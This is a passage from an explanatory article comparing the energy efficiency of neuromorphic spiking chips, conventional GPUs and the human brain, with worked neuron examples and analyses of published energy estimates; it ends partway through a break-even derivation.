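# Neuromorphic computing as a hardware path to general AI

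## What is neuromorphic hardware, and what is claimed for it?

Neuromorphic hardware is computer hardware that copies some feature of the nervous system. Most designs copy two features, placing memory beside the circuits that compute and doing work only when a signal arrives. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, named the field in 1990. Neuromorphic chips have been used mainly in sensors, small robots and brain research.

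The growth of AI has made neuromorphic hardware matter to more people. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expects roughly twice that by 2030. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so advocates of neuromorphic hardware conclude that AI could use far less power than it does now. That conclusion leads easily to larger claims about general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, whatever hardware it runs on.

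### The price of fetching a weight

An ordinary processor stores data in one place and does arithmetic in another. When it runs a neural network, most of the data are weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects the next. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), in which the chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. The chip must first fetch the weight from memory. In a data-centre GPU, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Moving data this way takes more time and much more energy than computing with it, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

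In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) laid out a standard multiply-accumulate (MAC) circuit for 8-bit numbers and simulated it gate by gate on real data. They used a 5-nanometre-class process, the manufacturing generation of recent data-centre GPUs. In the simulation, the arithmetic for one MAC used 246 femtojoules, or about a quarter of a picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule).

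Estimates of the memory's energy use differ by a factor of two. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give a rough figure of 40 watts for a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, delivering 1,638 gigabytes a second, or about 3 pJ per bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised for generating text, uses a reported 3.44 pJ per bit for the previous generation, HBM3e. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, projected 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit for HBM4, using a power model they built from measurements of the current that 36 older HBM2 chips draw. Fetching an 8-bit weight therefore takes between 24 and 54 pJ, roughly 100 to 220 times the energy of the MAC that uses it. Only the order of magnitude of that ratio deserves much trust, because the MAC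 figure comes from a simulation and the memory figures come partly from a projection. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation and about 5 pJ per bit for a memory access, which implies a ratio above 500 for 16-bit weights.

Readers will often see a larger, thousandfold gap. Patel and Singh also give it, comparing 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for one off-chip access with a few picojoules for an operation. These figures come from a table by the engineer Mark Horowitz for 45-nanometre chips, which are many generations old, although Patel and Singh call the process modern. Each access also delivers 64 bits, enough for eight 8-bit weights, so the energy per weight is an eighth of what the comparison suggests.

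How much of this shows up in a working machine depends on how often the machine can reuse a weight after fetching it. *RPU* reports that Nvidia's H100 GPU uses about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation when its arithmetic units are busy, and 10 to 1,000 times more when it serves few users at once. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured an extreme case, running a small language model of 1.7 billion weights on Nvidia's much larger B300. With one user, the GPU used 994 millijoules per token (a word or piece of a word), though the arithmetic alone needs 0.89. With sixteen users sharing each fetch of the weights, it used 347 millijoules per token. Both engineers work for a start-up selling a rival chip, and they attribute part of the excess to layers of software rather than to memory. Their result still points in the same direction as other findings. Olgun and colleagues measured the memory of Nvidia's H200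 drawing up to 248 watts, about 35% of that GPU's power budget, under a deliberately demanding test.

The gap is also widening. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### How a spiking chip avoids the trip

Neuromorphic hardware keeps each weight next to the circuit that uses it, and accesses it only when there is something to compute. The best-known designs do this with a spiking neural network (SNN), whose units keep an internal state over time and communicate by spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing signals.

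Such a chip divides its units, or neurons, among many small cores. Each core has its own memory, which holds the current state of its neurons and the weights of their connections. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short digital message that usually contains only an address identifying which neuron the spike concerns. Engineers call this address-event representation, and *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants, from early artificial retinas to current processors. A network on the chip carries the message to the cores that hold the receiving neurons. Only the cores that receive a message look up connection weights, which they add to the states of the receiving neurons. If a neuron's state reaches a threshold, it fires in turn and the process repeats.

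The savings come from keeping memory close to arithmetic and from skipping work when inputs are silent. A chip can have the first without the second. For example, the design that Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose stores all weights on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic, but it uses ordinary 8-bit numbers and no spikes.

Keeping memory local also has a drawback, because only a small amount of fast memory fits on a processor. Ma and Patterson write that Cerebras and Groq, two makers of conventional accelerators, tried to do without external memory but had to add it later, when language models became too large for their chips.

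### One neuron by hand

Many spiking chips decide when a neuron fires with some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The neuron adds up what arrives, loses a little of the total as time passes, and fires when the total is high enough. In discrete time steps the rule has three parts:

Update: u(t) = λ · v(t−1) + Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(t)

Threshold: the neuron fires if u(t) ≥ θ

Reset: v(t) = 0 if the neuron fired; otherwise v(t) = u(t)

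Here v is the neuron's state, which carries over from one step to the next. The leak factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that state that remains after each step. Each sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that input, and θ is the threshold. In a common variant, the reset subtracts θ instead of setting the state to zero, so any excess carries over.

For example, a neuron with λ = 0.5 and θ = 1 starts from zero and has three inputs: A with weight 0.8, B with weight 0.6, and C with weight −0.4, which makes the neuron less likely to fire.

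| Step | Spikes arriving | Left after the leak | Added | u | Fires? | v carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 |
| 2 | none | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 |
| 4 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 6 | B and C | 0 | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

The result depends on timing. A at step 1 and B at step 3 do not fire the neuron, because too much leaks away during the empty step between them. B at step 3 and A at step 4 do fire it, and would have even if the neuron's state had been zero before step 3 (0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1). An ordinary artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights and passes on the sum, has no memory of earlier inputs.

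Five spikes arrived, so the core read five weights and made five additions. It never had to multiply a weight by an input, since a spike is either there or not. For a still image, an ordinary unit would read the three inputs as numbers and finish after three MACs. It would need 18 if it recomputed its sum of three inputs at each of the six steps. The spiking neuron also has to multiply by λ at every step to apply its leak, unless the chip waits for the next spike and then applies several steps of leak at once.

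An analog circuit gets the leak for nothing. In continuous time the state between spikes follows

τ · dv/dt = −v + I(t)

where I is the input and τ, the time constant, says how slowly the state fades. The two forms agree if λ = e^(−Δt/τ) for steps of length Δt, so a time constant of 20 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond give λ ≈ 0.95. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya (2019), in *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents*, describe a small circuit whose output current obeys an equation of this form, because charge drains from a capacitor at a steady relative rate. No clock has to tick and no processor has to multiply. They recommend time constants between 5 and 500 milliseconds for speech, gestures and the movements of robots, so that the circuit fades at about the speed at which its input changes.

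### Mead's founding idea

Neuromorphic computing began with the idea that the physics of a transistor can do the computing. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Carver Mead (1990) noted that a digital operation on the machines of his day used about a million times more energy than switching a single transistor. He attributed a factor of about 100 to wiring, because most of the energy went into charging the wires that carry signals rather than into the transistors themselves. The remaining factor of 10,000 was the number of transistors that a digital chip switches to perform one operation. Mead thought this wasteful. The current through a transistor rises exponentially with the voltage on its gate, much as the current through a nerve membrane does, and currents that flow into the same wire add up without an adding circuit. Digital engineers discard these properties by reducing every signal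 to 0 or 1, and then rebuild multiplication out of logic gates.

Mead's main example was an artificial retina he had developed with Misha Mahowald. Resistors join each pixel to its six neighbours, and the voltage on this mesh settles at a weighted average of the light nearby. Each pixel outputs the difference between its own light and that average, which brings out edges and lets the retina work in both bright and dim scenes. Mead reported that analog chips of this kind used 10,000 times less power than comparable digital systems. But that figure depends on an estimate of how many digital operations would be equivalent to the retina's behaviour, and it describes a chip that does only one job.

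Mead also said that both digital and analog designers could gain the factor from wiring, since either can keep data close to where they use it. Three decades later, in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) put the loss from moving data at a factor of more than 1,000 and described digital chips that had already recovered much of it. He now saw neural networks on general-purpose machines and neuromorphic chips as converging. If he is right, part of what made his 1990 proposal attractive no longer separates neuromorphic chips from good conventional ones.

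### What the word covers

Mead used "neuromorphic" for analog circuits that imitate nervous tissue, but others soon used it more loosely. *Neuromorphic engineering*, a talk from 1999, defines the field as building systems that use either the physical properties of nervous systems or their ways of representing information, and says it is not limited to analog circuitry or any other single tool. By 2017, when Schuman, Potok and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 papers in *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware*, the word covered almost any hardware for neural networks that departs from the usual split between processor and memory. Their catalogue ranges from detailed models of the ion channels in a nerve cell to the weighted sum used in ordinary deep learning. Kudithipudi and colleagues use a narrower definition. They leave IBM's NorthPole chip out of their chart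 of the field's progress because neurons are not its core computing units, though it would qualify under the broader definition.

Neuromorphic chips can differ in three separate ways: whether their circuits are digital or analog, whether their units send spikes, and whether they can change their own weights while running.

Indiveri and Sandamirskaya point out that digital neuromorphic chips usually save space by using one circuit to simulate many neurons in turn. At every update, the circuit must load a neuron's state from a block of memory and store it again, so some data still moves back and forth even though memory sits beside computation. An analog chip gives each neuron its own circuit and holds the state on a capacitor inside it. With no input, such a circuit spends no energy on switching. However, every added neuron takes up more area, and the circuits behave unevenly because no two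 manufactured transistors are quite alike. The first silicon retina, for example, produced a random pattern under perfectly even light.

Whether a chip uses spikes is independent of this. Mead's silicon retina worked with continuous voltages, and several digital chips send ordinary numbers or "graded" spikes that carry a value.

Most neural networks learn on one machine and then run elsewhere with fixed weights. Some neuromorphic chips can adjust their weights while running, using only information available at each connection. In the best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger if its input tends to spike just before the receiving neuron fires.

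| Chip | Circuits | Signals | Learns on the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mead's adaptive retina | analog | continuous voltages | yes, in a simple way |
| ROLLS (Zurich) | analog and digital | spikes | yes |
| Neurogrid (Stanford) | analog and digital | spikes | no |
| TrueNorth (IBM) | digital | spikes | no |
| Loihi (Intel) | digital | spikes | yes |
| NorthPole (IBM) | digital | ordinary numbers | no |

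The answers to all three questions are opposite for TrueNorth and Mead's retina. Even chips that seem similar can perform very differently. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya compare seven spiking chips that mix analog and digital circuits. Four of them learn and three do not. Five have a published figure for the energy used in one synaptic operation, which is the handling of one spike at one connection, and those figures range from 0.077 to 31 picojoules, a factor of about 400. A result for one neuromorphic chip is therefore weak evidence about another, and a claim that neuromorphic hardware uses less energy needs to specify the chip and the task.

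### Three claims

The *efficiency claim* is that neuromorphic hardware uses less energy than conventional hardware to do the same task. Mead, who first made the claim, estimated that the brain was 10 million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine. He argued that engineers could close much of the gap by copying how the brain uses its components. Schuman and colleagues found that parallelism and speed motivated most early work, but that low power had overtaken both by the 2010s to become the field's main motivation. Testing the claim requires holding the task and accuracy fixed, measuring the whole system, and comparing it with a conventional system optimised with equal effort.

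The *enabling claim* is that such hardware makes brain-like learning practical and so brings general AI sooner. Kudithipudi and colleagues come closest to making this claim. They list "dynamic and local learning" among the advantages of neuromorphic systems because it avoids the energy that backpropagation, the standard training method, uses to send errors back through every layer. They also believe the field may be close to its own "AlexNet moment". AlexNet was the 2012 image-recognition network that two GPUs made possible and that set off the boom in deep learning. Schuman and colleagues had earlier expressed a similar hope for chips that learn continuously as brains do, but admitted that the mechanisms of such learning were "still not well understood".

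Neither group says that general AI will arrive earlier as a result. To conclude that, one would also have to assume that general AI depends on a kind of learning that conventional accelerators make too slow or too expensive. Kudithipudi and colleagues weaken the case for special hardware by granting that ordinary top-down engineering could reach the same optimisations, though they argue that imitating evolution's solutions is quicker.

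The *necessity claim* is that no one can reach general AI without brain-like hardware. None of these engineers goes that far. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya sound closest, since they argue that the hardware must match the computing principles behind adaptive behaviour. But their aim is a small robot or sensor that runs on very little power, and they do not say that a larger machine of another kind would fail to be intelligent. Mead leaned the other way, since he saw nothing in nervous tissue that electronics could not emulate. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for a mind, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. But he was writing about understanding, and he allowed that a computer might behave as if it understood. His argument therefore does not establish the necessity claim if general AI is defined only by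 the work a system can do.

Some of the three claims could be true and others false. A single general AI running on conventional accelerators would refute the necessity claim but not the efficiency claim, since the same system might still run more efficiently on neuromorphic chips. The enabling claim is the hardest to settle because doing so requires comparing when general AI arrives with when it would have arrived if engineers had built different hardware.

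## What does a 20-watt brain show about how efficient computers could be?

Many advocates of neuromorphic hardware start from the brain's power use. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, recently made a version of their argument at the SGLang Summit in San Francisco. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that he plans to devote 10 to 15 years to a new kind of chip modelled on the human brain, which might be neuromorphic. His benchmark is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while today's AI racks draw thousands of times more. *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reports that Intel's technology chief had already included neuromorphic computing in the company's roadmap in November 2026.

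Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. The human brain is generally intelligent.
3. Therefore general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts.
4. Therefore a computer that copies the brain's design should come close to 20 watts.

The first three steps are sound. The fourth follows only if the brain's low power comes from its design rather than from living tissue, and if engineers can build the relevant parts of that design in silicon.

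### Where the energy goes

The 20-watt figure is approximate and refers to the energy in the glucose that the brain takes up. Cells burn glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and lose part of the energy as heat. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) gives 17 watts for the glucose, following an audit by William Levy and Victoria Calvert of the University of Virginia. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the energy that ATP releases, giving 9.6 watts for the whole brain and 4.4 for the cortex, its folded outer layer. A factor of two hardly matters when comparing the brain with a computer that draws thousands of times more power, but it matters in the closer comparisons below.

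Most of the energy used for signalling goes into pumping ions. A neuron keeps more sodium outside its membrane than inside. Each signal lets some sodium in, and the cell uses ATP to pump it out again. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) used anatomical and physiological data to estimate how this energy use breaks down in rodent grey matter. They attributed 47% to spikes, 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons, and 13% to the resting potential, the voltage a neuron maintains when it isn't firing.

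The estimated share for spikes was too high because it relied on a measurement from the giant axon of the squid, where four times as much sodium enters during a spike as the voltage change requires. In the main neurons of the mammalian cortex, the ratio is only 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used the new value and found that spikes take 21% of signalling energy, resting potentials 20%, and receptors on the receiving side of synapses 50%. Signalling energy excludes housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out proteins, which takes between a quarter and a half of all the energy used. Their total for the cortex accounts for only 54% to 82% of the energy use others had measured in rats.

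Levy and Calvert divided the cortex's energy use by purpose instead of by cell mechanism. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) estimated that the human cortex spends 0.2 watts on computation and more than 20 times as much on long-distance communication. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 for communication. These numbers depend heavily on what counts as computation. Howarth and colleagues assign half of signalling energy to receptors, where a neuron combines its inputs, which is hard to reconcile with computation using only about 3% of the energy. If Levy and Calvert are even roughly right, though, most of the cortex's power goes into moving information, much as it does in a GPU.

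The brain also uses a lot of energy when it has little to do. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an analysis that found a brain working on a task used only 5% more energy than a brain at rest. A resting brain still produces many spikes, but even under anaesthesia deep enough to stop them, the brain uses at least 40% as much ATP as it does under mild anaesthesia, according to *Unsupervised sleep-like plasticity*. An ideal event-driven chip would use almost no energy when there were no spikes.

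### The energy of one synaptic event

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. It is the closest thing in the brain to the MAC of an ordinary neural network, because it applies one connection's strength to one input. The average energy per event is

E = P / (S × r)

where P is the power, S the number of synapses and r the average number of spikes per second that each receives. None of the three is known well.

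*The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* gives estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for S, the number of synapses in the brain. Multiplying the brain's 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses, a typical number for a cortical neuron, gives 6 × 10¹⁴. That is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive about four excitatory inputs each. For r, the average firing rate, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) uses 0.7 spikes a second in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, while *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4.

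| Case | Power | Synapses | Spikes per second | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few synapses, slow firing | 20 W | 10¹⁴ | 0.7 | 290 femtojoules |
| Middle | 20 W | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 40 femtojoules |
| Many synapses, fast firing | 20 W | 10¹⁵ | 4 | 5 femtojoules |
| Cortex alone, counted as ATP | 4.4 W | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 30 femtojoules |

The lowest figure is the least likely. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a calculation that if neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes a second, they would need more energy than the whole brain uses.

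Two other methods give similar values. Sandberg also reports a bottom-up estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, in which passing on one spike at a synapse takes about 100,000 ATP molecules, or 10 femtojoules. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) finds that the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse every second. If each synapse receives one spike a second, this is 10 to 18 femtojoules per spike, at the energy per molecule used in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons*. A few tens of femtojoules therefore seems a fair estimate, though it could be up to ten times too high or too low.

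The simulated 8-bit MAC in the previous section used 246 femtojoules, about six times the middle value of 40. Fetching its weight from external memory took another 24,000 to 54,000 femtojoules, or 600 to 1,350 times the middle value. The brain's figure already includes the energy for storing the connection's strength, sending the spike and keeping the cells alive. So the brain's advantage is modest at most in arithmetic, but very large in memory access. A GPU can narrow the memory gap by using each fetched weight for many users.

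Low energy per event is also not enough to make a brain. The ROLLS chip uses 77 femtojoules per synaptic operation, according to Indiveri and Sandamirskaya, which is well within the range in the table, but it has only 256 neurons.

### How many operations a second?

The other common comparison uses floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each addition or multiplication is one operation, so a MAC counts as two.

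*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. His methods included estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, scaling up from a part whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and using physics to set an upper limit. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. None of his methods estimates the minimum, since the brain's way of doing a task may not be the one that needs the least computation.

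Other estimates vary even more. Sandberg collects several, including Ralph Merkle's 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second and a median of 10¹⁸ from a survey of estimates by the research group AI Impacts. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* repeats a figure of at least 10¹⁷ for the synapses alone and warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how much biological detail matters. A full model of the ion currents in one patch of membrane takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's simpler neuron model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with 13 operations per millisecond. Nobody knows which details the brain's abilities depend on, and the choice between these two models changes the estimate by a factor of almost 100.

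Physics does rule out the very highest numbers, at least for ordinary computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts pays for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. (Sandberg's figure is about twice as high, because he uses too low a value for one erasure.)

For comparison with these estimates, Nvidia's specifications for the B200, a current GPU, list 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, without counting skipped zeros, at up to 1,000 watts. That is 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt.

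| FLOP/s that would match the brain | Brain, per watt (at 20 W) | Power a B200 would need at its peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 W |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 5 × 10¹³ | 220 W |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 22 kW |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance that more is needed) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 220 MW |

On Carlsmith's central figure the brain is about 11 times as efficient as the GPU. Within the range he finds plausible, the result runs from a GPU nine times as efficient as the brain to a brain 1,100 times as efficient as the GPU. Olin-Ammentorp, who counts one operation per synaptic event, puts the brain at about 20 × 10¹² operations per second per watt and finds that some 4-bit and 8-bit chips are getting close. (His text gives the brain 500 billion synapses, but the result only works with 500 trillion.)

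The arithmetic precision assumed for a computer can affect its comparison with the brain as much as assumptions about biology do. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares a 12-watt brain with Frontier, a supercomputer that performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, and concludes that present-day chips are very unlikely to support superintelligence. Frontier's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks rarely need. The B200's 8-bit rating is 56 times higher per watt. The physicist Lawrence Krauss was even more pessimistic in 2015, writing that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg replied that one can get "any answer you want" by assuming a number of operations for the brain and then calculating the energy.

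### Memory changes the comparison

Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, but real machines do not. The measurement of Nvidia's B300 in the previous section shows how much this can matter. The GPU was serving a single user, which is an extreme case, though a brain always works that way. It spent 0.994 joules per token on a model with 1.7 billion weights, which needs about 3.4 billion operations per token. That is about 3.4 × 10⁹ operations per joule, more than a thousand times below the B200's rated peak and about 15,000 times below the brain on Carlsmith's central figure.

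Memory capacity is also a problem. *The quantum mitochondrion* estimates that the brain's synapses hold 58 to 580 terabytes of information, assuming that each synapse can take 26 distinguishable strengths. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes a new Intel GPU for running AI models that draws 350 watts and supports up to 480 gigabytes of memory. Holding 58 terabytes would take about 120 of these cards, with a combined power rating of 42 kilowatts, and 580 terabytes would take ten times as many. If general AI needed that much quickly accessible memory, a conventional machine would use thousands of times more power than a brain, even if arithmetic used no energy. But nobody has shown that general AI needs that much, and much of what a brain stores may be redundant or may be used to run the body.

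Izhikevich could not store the connections of the brain-sized network he simulated. Carlsmith reports that they would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

### One brain and many users

Tan compares a rack with a single brain, but a rack serves many users at once because operators process their requests in batches. A rack that draws 5,000 times as much power as a brain and handles 5,000 conversations at once uses 20 watts per conversation.

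Olin-Ammentorp therefore compares energy per token. People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute, and he counts two tokens to a word, so a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. He finds that language models on an older Nvidia GPU, the A10, use about the same or less. The comparison favors the machines because he includes any model that scores at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 system far less capable than a person. It also counts all of the brain's power as used for speech, though a person who talks is also seeing, balancing and deciding what to say. The comparison does show that power alone is a poor measure of efficiency, because the machine may produce far more tokens per second.

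Learning complicates the energy comparison further. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a position paper by neuroscientists, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the 1,000 megawatt-hours or more that it took to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a rate of energy use and the second is a total. Over twenty years, a 20-watt brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as about 285 brains use in growing to adulthood. The number is much higher for newer models, because training computation has grown four- to fivefold each year. However, a company can copy a trained model to any number of machines without repeating the training, which is not possible with a brain.

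It is also unclear how much of the training gap is due to hardware. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli*, Ganguli said that people learn language from about 100 million words, while AI systems learn from about 10 trillion. A method that learned from a hundred-thousandth of the text would save energy on any chip. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence* explains the energy gap first in terms of algorithms, then in terms of how brains and computers are built.

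A newborn brain also comes with wiring that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. No one can usefully estimate how much energy that evolution used, but a fair comparison of the energy needed to learn from scratch would include it. That past energy use does not affect how much energy a finished brain needs to run, and engineers who copied the wiring would not have to repeat the process that produced it.

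Finally, a brain's power use doesn't include the body it needs. In a discussion of *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author estimates that GPUs could run a brain-sized network on about 1 kilowatt per copy if anyone knew the right algorithms. That is 100 times the power the author allows for the brain, but only 10 times what the whole person uses. The author adds that human labour costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy it uses, so a machine could be much less efficient than a brain and still be worth running.

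### What silicon would have to copy

The brain saves energy partly by being slow. A typical neuron fires about once a second, while a GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The brain makes up for this by having many components, with a separate physical synapse for every connection. A chip could also run slowly at a low voltage and use less energy per operation, but it would do less work for its price, and its transistors would leak current the whole time. Olin-Ammentorp notes that because GPUs are expensive, their owners want them to work as fast as possible.

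The brain's wiring is harder to copy. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a density of nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre for the mouse cortex, or about one per cubic micrometre. At that spacing, 10¹⁴ synapses in a single flat layer would cover 100 square metres. The human brain fits them into 1.2 litres because its wires run in all three dimensions. Chipmakers can stack layers of circuits, but they are far from filling a volume with them. If Levy and Calvert are right that communication uses most of the cortex's energy, short connections may matter more to its efficiency than how its neurons compute.

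Other features of the brain exist because it is alive. As Sandberg points out, evolution was limited to cells that run on one kind of metabolism and organisms that build themselves from the inside. The brain uses energy to replace proteins and pump sodium, but a chip needs to do neither, so engineers have no reason to imitate those processes. They can also use methods that neurons cannot, such as exact operations on a whole matrix of weights at once.

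For some tasks, silicon uses far less energy than the brain. In Sandberg's example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 20 watts, the person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt processor that needed ten microseconds would use a thousandth of a joule. Sorting is a narrow task, but the example shows that intellectual work can take less energy than the brain uses for it. The brain's own computation is also far from the physical limit on efficiency. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron falls short of the maximum possible bits per joule by a factor of 10⁸.

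Sandberg calls the energy use of the brain's computation "merely a proof of existence". It shows that the laws of physics allow general intelligence on 20 watts, but not that silicon can do the same or that a machine has to resemble a brain to get close. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya want to copy the brain, but they attribute the brain's efficiency advantage only partly to its hardware and write that researchers are still investigating the reasons.

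Current neuromorphic chips copy only some of the features that make the brain energy-efficient. They keep memory beside computation, which addresses the largest gap in the figures above, but they lack the brain's materials and its dense three-dimensional wiring. They also work only when a spike arrives, which saves more energy the less often a network's units fire.

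## When does a spiking chip use less energy than a conventional one?

A digital spiking chip saves energy if its units fire rarely enough. How rarely they must fire depends on which energy uses are counted and which conventional network is used for comparison. Spiking networks easily use less energy when only arithmetic is counted. But if the comparison also includes the energy used to move data, and the conventional network is equally compact, most spiking networks fire too often to save energy.

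### The usual argument for spikes

A spiking chip only has to add weights, while an ordinary one also has to multiply them by inputs. Many researchers estimate the resulting difference in energy use from Horowitz's 45-nanometre table, the source of the thousandfold memory gap mentioned earlier. In that table, a 32-bit multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) takes 4.6 pJ and a 32-bit addition 0.9 pJ, a ratio of 5.1. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026), for example, counts 4.6 pJ for every MAC in the ordinary network. For the spiking network, it counts 0.9 pJ for every spike that reaches a connection, except in the first layer, which receives ordinary numbers.

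The rest of the saving comes from units that don't fire. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes a spiking network that reconstructs images from the signals of retinal cells. Its units fire in 14.2% of time steps, and it performs 5 billion additions where an ordinary network of the same shape would perform 68 billion MACs, or 13.6 times as many operations. Each addition also uses 5.1 times less energy than a MAC (see the table), so the total saving is about 70-fold.

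Estimates like this are the norm. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 recent papers on spiking language models and spiking transformers (transformers are the type of network behind today's language models). Thirteen used the 45-nanometre figures in this way or nearly so, and none of the 17 reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware. The method had critics well before then. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) contrasts a study that counted only operations and found savings of up to 126-fold with one that also counted memory and found no difference.

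### A rival of equal precision

The 70-fold figure assumes that the ordinary network does a full MAC for every zero. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, although engineers who care about energy usually quantize a network, storing its numbers in a few bits. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each spiking network with a quantized "twin" that has the same connections and weights.

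Their method applies to rate coding, in which the number of spikes a unit fires represents its value. Over T time steps, a unit can fire from 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 possible values. A quantized unit needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent the same number of values. For T = 5, there are six values, so the twin uses 3-bit activations.

Suppose a unit has the value 3 out of 5. The spiking unit fires three times, and for each connection the chip delivers three spikes, reads the weight three times and does three additions. The conventional twin sends the binary number 011 once, reads the weight once and does one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC).

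Yan and colleagues prove that the twin can exactly match a single spiking neuron if the neuron has no leak, subtracts the threshold when it fires, and receives an input at each step that is at least zero and below the threshold. Outside those conditions, the neuron can represent no more values than its twin. In whole networks the match is only approximate, but when they converted image-recognition networks from one form to the other, accuracy usually changed by less than half a percentage point.

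### Break-even on arithmetic alone

Take one neuron with N inputs. Let γ be the twin's sparsity, the fraction of its activations that are zero, and let s be the spike rate. Yan and colleagues write the energy of computation as

Quantized: N · (1 − γ) · E_MAC + 2 · E_compare

Spiking: N · T · s · E_add + T · (E_compare + s · E_subtract + E_read + E_write)

The quantized neuron does a multiply-accumulate operation for each nonzero input, then two comparisons to keep its output within range. The spiking neuron does an addition for each incoming spike. At every time step it also reads its state, compares it with the threshold, subtracts the threshold if it fires, and writes the state back. These extra operations happen once per neuron at each time step rather than once per input, so they matter little when each neuron has thousands of inputs.

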